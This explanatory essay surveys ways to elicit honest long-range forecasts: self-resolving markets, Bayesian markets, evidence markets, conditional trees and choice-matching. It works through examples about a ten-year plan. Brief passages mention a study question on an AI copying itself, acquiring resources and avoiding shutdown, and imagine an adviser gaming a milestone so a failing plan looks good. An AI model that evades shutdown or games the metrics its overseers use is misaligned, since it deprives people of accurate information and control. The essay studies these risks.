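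The same can happen on the optimistic panel, whose prior is 0.9. A reviewer who likes the plan and says so moves the forecast only to 0.96 and expects to earn 0.025. If she pretends to dislike it, she moves the forecast to 0.72. With one more reviewer to come, she expects to earn 0.060 from this lie, because one person's impression usually isn't enough to undo it. With two more, she expects only 0.014, less than she would earn by being honest.

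The flat fee prevents this because the company scores a reviewer only against a reference who has seen at least k further reports. Later reviewers' impressions then "wash out" the effect of a lie.

### How many further reviewers the market needs

The theorem assumes that reviewers are rational and care only about their expected pay, and that they share a prior and all know that they do. It also assumes that different signals lead to different beliefs about the plan, so later reviewers can work out what an earlier one saw from her forecast. Finally, it assumes that signals are conditionally independent and that no reviewer's signal is too weak or too decisive.

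The required number of further reviewers depends mainly on how similar the signals are for good and bad plans. Srinivasan and colleagues measure this with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 when signals carry no information and 0 when they settle the question. For the ten-year plan it is

√(0.8 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.864.

Each further reviewer multiplies the theorem's upper limit on the gap between a reviewer's own belief and the last forecast she expects by 0.864. With weaker signals, the limit shrinks much more slowly:

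| Chance of a favourable impression if the plan will succeed / fail | Bhattacharyya coefficient | Further reviewers required by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.864 | 12 |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.953 | 23 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.995 | 295 |

When signals are weak, halving the difference between the two chances roughly quadruples the number. The company doesn't need to know the prior, but it does need to know how weak its reviewers' signals might be. That is hard to judge for a ten-year plan if nobody has checked such reviews against results.

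The formula is usually cautious, as the optimistic panel shows, but it gives too small a number at extreme prices. If the forecast has reached 0.999999, a reviewer who likes the plan gains by pretending to dislike it, even with 12 reviewers still to come. The gain is only about a millionth of a point, and more forecasts are of little use by then.

Suppose the company wants to score about 50 reviewers and sets k to 12. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting α to 1/(50 + 12), so that the market averages 62 reviewers. Each reviewer's forecast then has an 82 per cent chance of being scored. The market has an 18 per cent chance of ending within the first 12 reports, in which case everyone gets the flat fee.

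The company's costs are limited because each reviewer's payment is measured from the forecast before hers, so the intermediate forecasts cancel out in the total. Starting from 0.5, the scored reviewers together can earn at most ln 2, or 0.69 points. But this leaves little money for reviewers who arrive after the price has settled. The first reviewer gains an average of 0.13 points by reading the plan, while one who arrives when the forecast is 0.95 gains 0.027. If reading takes $300 worth of time, the company must pay at least $2,300 per point to interest the first and $11,000 for the second. The theorem assumes that reviewers already have their signals, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to future work.

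They also describe two isolated markets on the same question, each supplying the other's reference. Nobody can then distort her own reference, but reviewers are again tempted to shade their reports towards the prior until each market has enough of them. Each price also reflects only half the information.

A single market could instead pay each reviewer sooner by scoring her against whoever reports k places later. But if k is even, reviewers could earn infinite payments by alternating between forecasts of 0 and 1, because each would completely reverse the previous forecast and perfectly match the forecast she is scored against. Scoring everyone against the same last forecast prevents this. It also means that reviewers who all repeat the opening forecast earn nothing, which makes that uninformative equilibrium less attractive than honesty.

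### Manipulation, missing anchors and repeat traders

A market that closes at a fixed time and pays out its closing price is easy to manipulate. A supporter of the plan can buy contracts in the last minute and raise the price at which they pay out. In an ordinary market, other traders would profit by selling to the supporter at too high a price, because the payout would depend on the outcome. Here the payout is the raised price itself, so they don't have that reason to sell.

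Random stopping makes it harder for supporters to time their reports to come last, but if they make a tenth of the reports, one of them will still give the last forecast a tenth of the time. The company could reduce the last forecast's influence by averaging the last several. Srinivasan and colleagues also recommend averaging, but to make payments less variable.

Supporters can also pose as ordinary reviewers who liked the plan. If the other reviewers believe them, supporters need to make up about 37 per cent of the panel before the forecast for a bad plan tends to rise instead of fall. That share is hard to reach when a company chooses its reviewers, but not in an open market where one person can trade under several names.

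Brown and McCormick raise this problem in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) while looking for ways to settle disputes in online groups. The theorem assumes that everyone reports once, but without verified identities there is no way to tell whether the last k trades came from k different traders, and a dozen trades by one person don't contain a dozen independent impressions.

Their other main objection is to the assumption of a common prior. Suppose half the reviewers start from a prior of 0.5 and half from 0.9, and each group dismisses the other's forecasts as noise. If the last reviewer comes from the optimistic group, the company will pay the sceptics according to a prior they reject. The sceptics would do better to anticipate this and change their reports, so mutual dismissal can't be an equilibrium. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market isn't generally truthful when priors differ, though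 it may come close when the differences are small.

Lehmann objects that markets that settle on their own price are bubbles "without a fundamental value". In the theorem, reviewers' private impressions anchor the price, as long as those impressions are conditionally independent. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest anchoring it more firmly by putting k trusted reviewers at the end. The reviewers just before them then do best by being honest, and so on back to the beginning. With such a market, a company could use 12 people it trusts to check many others, instead of only asking those 12 for their own judgments.

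Ordinary prediction markets can also be manipulated. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a market that settled on "yes" although public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement had yet occurred. When people vote on how to settle a market, voters who hold its contracts may profit from a wrong decision. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with traders manipulating prices just before short-term Bitcoin markets settled, which they could do without corrupting the data source. An outcome therefore protects a market only if someone reports it honestly and traders can't cheaply influence it.

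### Experiments with self-resolving markets

Nobody has yet published a test of the market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues, who call such tests the most important next step. Existing experiments tested simpler markets, and their results are better than one would expect from the objections.

*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared three payment rules that didn't depend on the outcome with one that did. Companies were already using rules of the first kind to evaluate ideas for new products. The three rules produced forecasts almost as accurate as those of the market that paid according to the outcome. Prices and trading volumes were also very similar, except in the last few hours, when a trader who expects the market to settle on its own price has most to gain by moving that price.

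*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) offers an explanation for why such markets might work. It argues that traders need something to coordinate on, and that the content of the question is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. They should therefore adopt a convention of taking the question at face value and betting as if the true answer mattered. In a laboratory experiment, trading in these markets was highly similar to trading in markets that settle on the outcome.

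A follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), compared self-resolving markets with ordinary markets that were otherwise identical. Prices in the two markets on the same question were significantly more correlated than prices in randomly paired markets, and the two types had practically equivalent average accuracy.

These results support the face-value explanation, but that explanation depends on traders having nothing else to coordinate on. Reviewers of the ten-year plan might all know that the chief executive likes it, or that the adviser's last three plans won approval. They might then bet on approval instead of success. Reviewers who trade in the same market every year would also have time to learn that the true answer never affects their pay.

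Lehmann discusses a 2019 market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The researchers paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected the replications to determine their pay. So although the market correctly predicted 75 per cent of the results, its accuracy doesn't add to the evidence for self-resolving markets.

### Bayesian markets and peer betting

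The economist Aurélien Baillon proposed a simpler approach, the Bayesian market, in 2017. Reviewers trade on how many of them will say they liked the plan, rather than on whether it succeeds. Each contract pays the share of the panel that answers "favourable", so it is worth 80 cents if 80 per cent do. Reviewers who answer "favourable" may only buy, and those who answer "unfavourable" may only sell. The company picks a price at random and allows trading only if both groups are willing to trade at that price.

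A reviewer who liked the plan expects the contract to be worth 66.4 cents, and one who disliked it expects 41.1 cents. At a price of 50 cents, the first wants to buy and the second wants to sell, so both do best to answer honestly. On the optimistic panel the two values are 78 and 66 cents, and any price between them has the same effect. The company doesn't need to know the prior, because a random price will sometimes fall between the two values. But if every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely, people trade only about a quarter of the time on the original panel and an eighth of the time on the optimistic one.

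The profits also show which side to believe. In a large panel, a contract bought for 50 cents pays 80 cents if the plan will succeed and 30 cents if it will fail. The buyers therefore make money only if the plan will succeed, which is also the only case where "favourable" is the surprisingly popular answer.

In peer betting, people still bet on other people's answers, but without a market. In the experiment with boxes and marbles, participants made less effort with peer betting than with a bet on the truth.

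The ten-year plan example suggests one reason. Before reading the plan, a reviewer values a contract on the panel's answers at 55 cents and a contract on the plan's success at 50. If she can buy or sell one contract at that price after reading it, she gains an average of 12.5 cents on the panel's answers and 25 cents on the outcome. The chance of panel approval differs by only 50 percentage points between a plan that will succeed and one that will fail, so what she learns from reading is worth half as much when the contract is on the panel's answers. A company could compensate by doubling the stakes on those contracts.

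### Settling on submitted evidence

All these markets tell the company what reviewers think but not why. Two proposals from 2026 ask traders for their evidence as well.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of deciding which of two language models is better at a task. Traders bet on a model and submit test questions with answers. A question supports a model if the model answers it correctly. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, K, it calculates the share that support each model and draws the winner at random, giving the better-supported model a higher chance. A temperature setting, τ, determines how much higher.

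The randomness discourages traders from hiding evidence that would hurt their bets. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m of the K pieces can change her probabilities for the result by at most m/(τK) in total, added up over all the possible winners, by holding some back. Suppose a market on the ten-year plan settles after 100 pieces of evidence, and one reviewer has five. The table shows the effect of two temperatures, if each piece points to either success or failure:

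| Temperature | Most she can change the chance of settling on "success" | Chance of "success" if 70% of the evidence supports it | Chance of "success" if all the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 percentage points | 60% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 25 percentage points | 98% | More than 99.9% |

A market that is hard to influence therefore often settles against the evidence. Hossain and colleagues reply that this matters less than it seems, because the company can draw its own conclusion from the evidence, whichever side wins the bets.

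The market also pays traders directly for useful evidence, which they can submit without changing the forecast or taking any risk. The same improvement in the evidence earns about three and a half times as much when the forecast is 0.5 as when it is 0.95. A language model checks each submission to keep out bad evidence, and traders can challenge its verdict by putting up money.

This suits test questions better than strategic plans. A hundred test questions are a reasonable sample of a task. In a plan, one fatal flaw can outweigh 99 points in its favour, but the draw would count it as only one piece in a hundred.

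Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, combine a market with a public chat and let traders judge the weight of the evidence themselves. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money, and the market closes only after a period without trades. A random draw then settles the market as "true" with a probability equal to the final price. The organiser can give real rewards in proportion to each trader's final play money.

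Suppose contracts on the plan's success trade at 0.7 and a reviewer finds a serious flaw. She has too little play money to keep the price down by trading alone, because the others will treat an unexplained trade as noise. But she can sell contracts at 0.7 and then post her evidence in the chat. If it convinces the others, the price falls to, say, 0.2, and she expects to make 0.5 on each contract.

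Sharing reasons can also combine information that is lost when people share only their probabilities. Osipov and Osipov describe a case with three possible explanations, each with a probability of one third. One expert knows that the second is false, and another knows that the third is false, so each gives the first a probability of one half. If they learn only each other's probabilities, they can't tell whether they have ruled out the same explanation or different ones, and they may stay at one half. Sharing their evidence would show them that the first explanation is true.

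Osipov and Osipov haven't tested the whole system, but they cite an experiment in which people traded on the order in which three genes activate each other. When people could learn about each other's clues only through prices, the market failed to combine the clues in half the cases. When the clues were public, the final price closely matched the correct probability every time.

The argument holds only if others can verify the evidence and enough participants will move the price to match it. Anyone can confirm an error in the plan's budget by checking the arithmetic, but others can't verify an experienced reviewer's sense that the plan is too ambitious, so she may have no profitable way to share it.

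## Intermediate questions that resolve before the main one

Evidence is easiest to verify when it is a public event with a date. An intermediate question resolves soon, and its answer should change one's view of a long-range question. For the ten-year plan, the company could ask whether an outside laboratory will reproduce the plan's first result within two years.

The company can use such a question in two ways. It can score its reviewers' forecasts of the laboratory's result with an ordinary proper scoring rule, which gives them a reason to be honest and to study the plan. It can also revise its estimate of the plan's chances when the result comes in, eight years before the plan ends. Only the second use requires the company to know what the result implies about whether the plan will succeed.

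### What an answer is worth

Write U for the plan's success and C for a successful reproduction. The law of total probability connects them:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

P(U | C) and P(U | not C) are conditional forecasts, the chances of success that a forecaster would give if she knew how the laboratory's work had turned out. Forecasting sites collect them in pairs. In an example from Metaculus, people forecast the decline of Google's parent company twice, once assuming that Microsoft's Bing will have at least 5 per cent of the search market by March 2024 and once assuming that it won't.

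A forecaster can't expect the answer to push her in a particular direction, because the possible rises and falls in her estimate, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. What matters is how far she expects to move. One measure is the expected squared change in her estimate:

P(C) × P(not C) × [P(U | C) − P(U | not C)]².

She expects the answer to reduce her Brier penalty on the long-range question by the same amount. Learning the plan's outcome would give the largest expected reduction, P(U) × P(not U), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 0.5. The company can therefore express the value of any question as a percentage of that maximum.

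The table compares the question about the laboratory with one about whether the project will fill all its research posts within two years:

| | Laboratory reproduces the first result | Project fills all its posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if the plan will succeed | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Chance of "yes" if the plan will fail | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Overall chance of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.925 |
| Plan's chance of success after "yes" | 0.80 | 0.514 |
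| Plan's chance of success after "no" | 0.20 | 0.333 |
| Expected squared change | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Percentage of the maximum | 36% | 0.9% |

The company will almost certainly fill the posts whether or not the plan is any good, so it learns little from seeing them filled. A question about a dramatic event can be just as uninformative if the event is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a journal will retract the finding behind the plan if the plan is going to fail, and no chance if it is going to succeed. A retraction would reduce the plan's chance of success to zero, but the question is worth only 1 per cent of the maximum because a retraction probably won't happen. Karger and colleagues made the same point in their 2022 report with the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly increase the risk of human extinction through nuclear war but is too improbable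 to make a good question. Minor naval clashes in the South China Sea are much likelier but hardly change the risk. The best questions are about events between these extremes, both in how likely they are and in how much they would change the forecast.

Several questions can be better than one if their answers don't repeat each other. Three independent milestones, each as informative as the laboratory's result, would together be worth 66 per cent of the maximum, while three that always turned out the same way would still be worth 36 per cent. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, following Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, recommends using clusters of questions as early signs of which of several imagined futures is emerging.

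### The forecasts that nobody can score

A proper score on the near event gives forecasters a reason to be honest only about that event. Suppose a reviewer liked the plan and gives it a 0.727 chance of success. She should put the chance of a successful reproduction at 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.2 = 0.636. If she is honest, her conditional forecasts for the plan are 0.914 after a successful reproduction and 0.4 after a failed one, which average to 0.727 when weighted by the chance of each result.

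Now suppose she wants the company to fund the plan for reasons of her own. She still reports 0.636 for the laboratory, because the company will score that number in two years. But she gives conditional forecasts of 0.99 and 0.8, which imply a 0.92 chance that the plan will succeed. Her score doesn't change. Checking her forecasts against the law of total probability doesn't reveal the misreporting either, because they are consistent with each other. The check would detect only contradictory forecasts, such as a 0.5 chance that the plan succeeds overall but at least a 0.6 chance whatever the laboratory finds.

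One remedy is for the company to supply the link between the laboratory test and the plan's quality. If it knows that good plans pass the test 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, it can ask reviewers only for the probability that the plan will pass. A reviewer who liked the plan will report 0.636 and one who disliked it 0.333, so the company can infer their impressions. This is peer prediction with the laboratory's result in place of a colleague's report, so a reviewer does best to be honest even if all her colleagues are lying. But the company has to know the 80 and the 20, which is hard for a plan unlike any it has seen.

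The company could also break the ten years into shorter steps. If the plan has a second milestone in year five, the company can ask for the chance of reaching it given a successful reproduction, and score the answer in year five if the reproduction succeeded. This leaves fewer links unscored, but the last one, from year five to year ten, remains. The incentive to answer honestly also weakens when the condition is unlikely. If a forecast is scored only when an event with a 5 per cent chance occurs, the expected reward for honesty is a twentieth of the normal one.

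Karger and colleagues propose filling the gap by using reciprocal scoring for each link, which would reward agreement instead of accuracy.

### Conditional trees

In the examples so far, the useful questions were already known, but finding them is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding them based on conditional trees, which are diagrams of events leading to a long-range outcome. Each link in the tree has a number showing how much the event changes the probability of what follows.

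Karger and colleagues' 2022 report contrasts a good question tree with a bad one, using made-up probabilities. The first question in the good tree is whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. The chance of global economic growth above 15 per cent a year by 2045 is 45 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. The first question in the bad tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15 per cent either way.

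They propose to rate the first event in a tree, A, by its evidence ratio. For a later event X, this is

|mean P(X | A) − mean P(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread of the forecasts),

where the means and the spread are taken across a panel of forecasters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high if the panel agrees that A matters a lot. But it would also be high if the whole panel shared the same mistake about A, and it takes no account of how likely A is.

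For their trial of the method, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a measure that does take this into account. Their long-range question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The trial had four stages:

1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the risk of extinction and named plausible earlier events that would greatly change their estimates. They could win $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview.
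2. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.
3. Eight highly skilled forecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view of the risk.
4. The researchers calculated what percentage of the uncertainty about extinction each question would be expected to remove.

They then compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. These are some of the highest scores from each group:

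| Subject of the question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or free movement by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

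Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant because there were so few forecasters.

The comparison favours the interviews, because nobody had chosen the platform questions for what they might reveal about extinction. The forecasters also made many of their estimates in a minute or less. A more basic limitation is that "informative" here means that eight people expected to change their minds. Until 2100, nobody can score the conditional forecasts behind that expectation. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would. That would show whether they were sincere and understood their own reasoning, but not whether the revisions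 were right.

The top question is very informative because large-scale deaths caused by AI would be a long step towards extinction. A government would prefer an earlier warning, but earlier events usually reveal less. Even the top question removes only about 6 per cent of the uncertainty, so the 36 per cent in the laboratory example is probably too high for a real ten-year plan.

The institute has published its most informative questions for anyone to forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs four of them with the question about extinction. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes another use for such trees. A reader who disagrees with a forecast can keep the structure of the forecaster's tree, enter his own probabilities and see where the results differ.

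### Looking for questions that would settle a disagreement

In a related study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for intermediate questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. They started from the gap between experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

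The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

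Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much each question would narrow the gap when it resolved. The ten-year plan is an example of a good result. The estimates of a reviewer who liked the plan and one who disliked it differ by 0.505. If the laboratory reproduces the result, their estimates become 0.914 and 0.533, and if it doesn't, 0.4 and 0.067. The gap shrinks by about a quarter in the first case and about a third in the second.

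The best question in the AI study asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by 1.2 points, or about 5 per cent. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its capabilities, did worse.

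A question can matter a lot to one person without settling an argument. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary participants, each of whom gives some event a 20 per cent chance:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
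| Risk of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Risk if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Value by squared change | 4.7% of the maximum | 1.4% of the maximum |
| Value by logarithmic score | 5.2% of the maximum | 9.3% of the maximum |

The squared measure gives the sceptic's question almost no value because all her probabilities are small, even though the event would more than triple her estimate. A measure based on the logarithmic score gives more weight to such proportional changes. It also matches Rosenberg and colleagues' description of these questions and is probably the better choice for rare disasters.

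The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems safe, and sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or demonstrations of an AI seeking power. Many in both groups would also learn a lot from whether people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030. Such changes are easy to observe, but a question about them again asks forecasters to predict other people's opinions.

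The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests why a better intermediate question may not exist. If a single near-term event could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The groups also had very different timescales. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 per cent. Because the timescales differ so much, most of what happens before 2030 is compatible with both views.

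### Choice-matching

The company still wants some reason to believe what its reviewers say about the distant outcome. Choice-matching, proposed in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019), provides one by tying an answer that can't be checked to a task that can. In the standard version, respondents predict how other people will answer. The task can also be a purchase or a forecast of an event, so an intermediate question could serve as the task.

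The company could ask each reviewer whether her impression of the plan is favourable, and how likely the laboratory is to reproduce the result. After two years it pays her

λ × her own score + (1 − λ) × the average score of the other reviewers who gave the same impression,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the scores come from a proper scoring rule applied to the forecasts of the laboratory's result. She receives nothing if any of the possible impressions has no takers among the other reviewers.

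Her own score and the group's score give her reasons to forecast the laboratory's result honestly and to choose the group that matches her impression, respectively. If she liked the plan and the others are honest, the reviewers who say they liked it will have forecast 0.636, as she did, and those who say they disliked it will have forecast 0.333. She therefore expects the Brier penalty to be (0.636 − 0.333)² = 0.092 higher if it is based on the second group's forecast. If λ is a half, lying about her impression lowers her expected score by 0.046 points.

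Cvitanić and colleagues assume in their proof that everyone with the same impression makes the same forecast, but they show that it is enough for those people's forecasts to be closer to each other than to everyone else's. The company doesn't need to know the prior. As in most of these methods, reviewers could still agree to swap the labels, but they would gain nothing by it. If they all agreed to give the same answer, they would receive nothing under the rule about missing answers, and none of them would lose by breaking the agreement.

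The method fails if people with different long-range views make the same near-term forecasts. Suppose two reviewers both give the laboratory a 60 per cent chance, but one thinks success there would nearly guarantee the plan's success and the other that it would hardly matter. They would earn the same in either group, so neither has a reason to be honest about the plan. Something similar happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but not about extinction.

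A reviewer may also join a group because its members are good forecasters. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of a survey about occupations, in which someone might pretend to be a labour economist to share in the economists' better predictions. If the reviewers who like the plan tend to be the experts on laboratories, others have a reason to say they like it too.

A field test in Warsaw shows how hard it is to tell whether the method works. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked residents how much extra tax they would pay each year for five years to fund solar panels in the city's public spaces. The project was hypothetical, so nobody could check the answers. Before answering, respondents divided 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a charity that plants forests, and the researchers carried out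 the choices of a few respondents drawn at random.

The researchers told half the sample that they would draw three more people at random and replace each person's own division of the money with the average division chosen by people willing to pay a similar amount for solar panels. Someone who exaggerated her enthusiasm for solar power might therefore end up giving more to the forest than she wanted.

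The 195 people in the final sample offered significantly more for the panels under choice-matching than in an ordinary survey. If people mainly exaggerate their generosity in hypothetical questions, as they did in the donation experiments with the Bayesian truth serum, choice-matching should have lowered their offers. Zawojska and Krawczyk consider the increase compatible with greater honesty, since people may understate what they would pay if they think their answer will determine their own bill. But the study had no real payments for solar panels to compare with, so we can't tell whether the higher answers were more or less honest. People in the choice-matching group had also just read about the link between their gift to the forest and their answer on solar power, and may have raised that answer to be consistent with their gift.

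Cvitanić and colleagues had hoped that choice-matching would be easier to explain than the truth serum, but only 58 per cent of respondents said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81 per cent in the ordinary survey. Respondents had only a small chance of being drawn, which weakened the incentive. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calculate the sample size they needed or register an analysis plan.

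### Does short-run skill carry over?

A company that can't yet check its reviewers' predictions about year ten might trust the reviewers who were right about year two. That is reasonable only if both predictions depend on the same skill.

The evidence is encouraging for forecasts a year or two ahead. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* describes a tournament that Norway's defence research establishment ran from 2017. Its 1,375 participants answered 240 questions with an average horizon of 521 days, about four times as long as in the American tournament that first identified superforecasters. In a preliminary analysis, a small group again did much better than the rest. Their standardised Brier score was −0.36, almost the same as the −0.37 for the American superforecasters' initial forecasts.

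Paal also cites an earlier study in which Tetlock found that experts' judgments about events more than five years ahead were about as accurate as random guesses. If nobody has much skill at forecasting that far ahead, a good record on short-term questions can't identify skilled long-term forecasters. Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to fall as forecasts reach further ahead but to remain somewhat better than chance. They concede that nobody yet knows how quickly the connection between near and distant events weakens.

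The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more direct test, because some of its questions have now resolved. A September 2025 follow-up found that both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the benchmark results that AI systems later achieved.

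This is a serious failure for a group selected for its accuracy, and it should reduce confidence in the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence against their low estimate of extinction risk. The benchmark questions were closely related, so a single mistake about the pace of progress could explain most of the errors. In the study of disagreements, progress in many AI capabilities was not among the events that participants thought would change their view of the risk. The follow-up also doesn't clearly favour the experts' higher estimates, since short-run accuracy across the whole tournament was almost unrelated to views on long-term risk.

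How far an intermediate result should change a forecast depends on how closely it is connected to the main question. Suppose one group of reviewers gives the ten-year plan a 0.8 chance of success and another gives it 0.2. The company trusts them equally, so its own estimate is 0.5. Then an intermediate event occurs that the optimists had given a probability of 0.6 and the pessimists 0.3. If being right about the intermediate event means being right about the plan, the company should now trust the optimists twice as much as the pessimists, and its estimate rises to 0.6. If there is only an even chance that the intermediate event has any bearing on which group is right about the plan, the estimate rises to 0.55. If it has no bearing, the estimate stays at 0.5. The Forecasting Research Institute asks how far accuracy about 2030 should increase our trust in a forecast for 2100, and leaves the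 question open.

### Generating questions automatically

Even short-run skill takes many questions to measure. Suppose one reviewer correctly gives each of a series of independent events a 70 per cent chance, and another gives each 60 per cent. The company would need about 340 events before the expected difference between their average Brier scores exceeded twice its standard error. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews to produce 75 questions, and they describe the labour required as a main drawback of their method.

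Language models can now do much of this work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents searched the web and proposed 14,073 questions. Other agents checked these for difficulty, clarity and how likely an AI was to find the answer later. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

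The researchers estimate that about 96 per cent of the questions were clear enough to resolve, compared with about 92 per cent of the human-written questions on Metaculus. AI agents also found the answers, which matched those of a careful human checker in 96 of 100 cases. The checker took an average of 13 minutes per question. More capable models made better forecasts, as they should if the questions measure skill. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had a score of 0.179.

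So a company can now get hundreds of questions for scoring its reviewers at low cost, but it is harder to get hundreds that bear on its plan. Bosse and colleagues' agents rejected vague or trivial questions, but didn't check whether the answer would change anyone's view of a more distant event. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates questions from research papers and filters them partly by importance, which is closer to what the company needs. The company could also have models estimate the two conditional forecasts for each question, then keep the questions with the highest expected change in belief. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest using language models for parts of their process. But this would select questions that are informative according to the models' own conditional forecasts, which would be as hard to check as anyone else's.

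### Aiming at the milestone

An intermediate question can also lose its value because people know about it. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in their trees to cause the final outcome. An event that merely tends to accompany success is useful to a forecaster who only observes, but it becomes unreliable if someone can cause the event without causing the success.

The adviser who wrote the ten-year plan could do this if it learned that the company will judge the plan by whether the laboratory reproduces the first result. It could put an easy experiment first, so that a plan that will eventually fail has a 60 per cent chance of passing the test instead of 20 per cent. A successful reproduction should then raise the company's estimate only from 0.5 to 0.57, but a company that doesn't notice the change will still raise it to 0.8. The question's value falls from 36 per cent of the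 maximum to about 5 per cent.

The adviser may also damage the plan. If moving money and staff to the early experiment reduces the plan's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, the true chance after a successful reproduction is 0.47, so the company would pass its milestone with a lower chance of success than it started with. Its reviewers wouldn't necessarily warn it, because a proper score rewards them for predicting the laboratory's result, not for pointing out that the result has become a poor guide to the plan's success.

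The company can make this harder by letting the outside laboratory choose which result to test, or by asking the reviewers for new conditional forecasts after they see how the plan treats the milestone. It could also write a large pool of questions and draw a few at random once the adviser has finished the plan. To be safe, the adviser would then have to do well on the whole pool, which is closer to making a good plan. But unless the company first removes the uninformative questions, most of those it draws will probably resemble the one about filling research posts.

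## Collusion and agreement without information

Reviewers whose pay depends on each other's reports can aim at agreement instead of accuracy. They may collude explicitly by agreeing on an answer before they start. They may drift towards a constant answer without discussing it. Or they may all judge a plan by something easy to observe, such as its length, instead of reading it carefully. In each case the reports match but contain little or no information. A remedy for constant answers does not stop reviewers from relying on a shared cue such as length.

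### Explicit collusion

Under basic peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, honest reviewers of the ten-year plan average −0.66. If they all agree to write "favourable" without reading it, each scores −0.41, and if they agree on "unfavourable", each scores −0.53. At $5,000 per point, roughly the rate that makes $300 worth of reading worthwhile, agreeing on "favourable" earns each reviewer about $1,230 more than honesty and saves her the reading.

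With only two reviewers, the company can't solve this by changing the payments. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings about methods that ask two people only a single yes-or-no question. If honesty is an equilibrium of such a method, there is always an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Kong and colleagues showed that with more reviewers, a modified form of peer prediction with a carefully chosen scoring rule can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the company must still know the prior.

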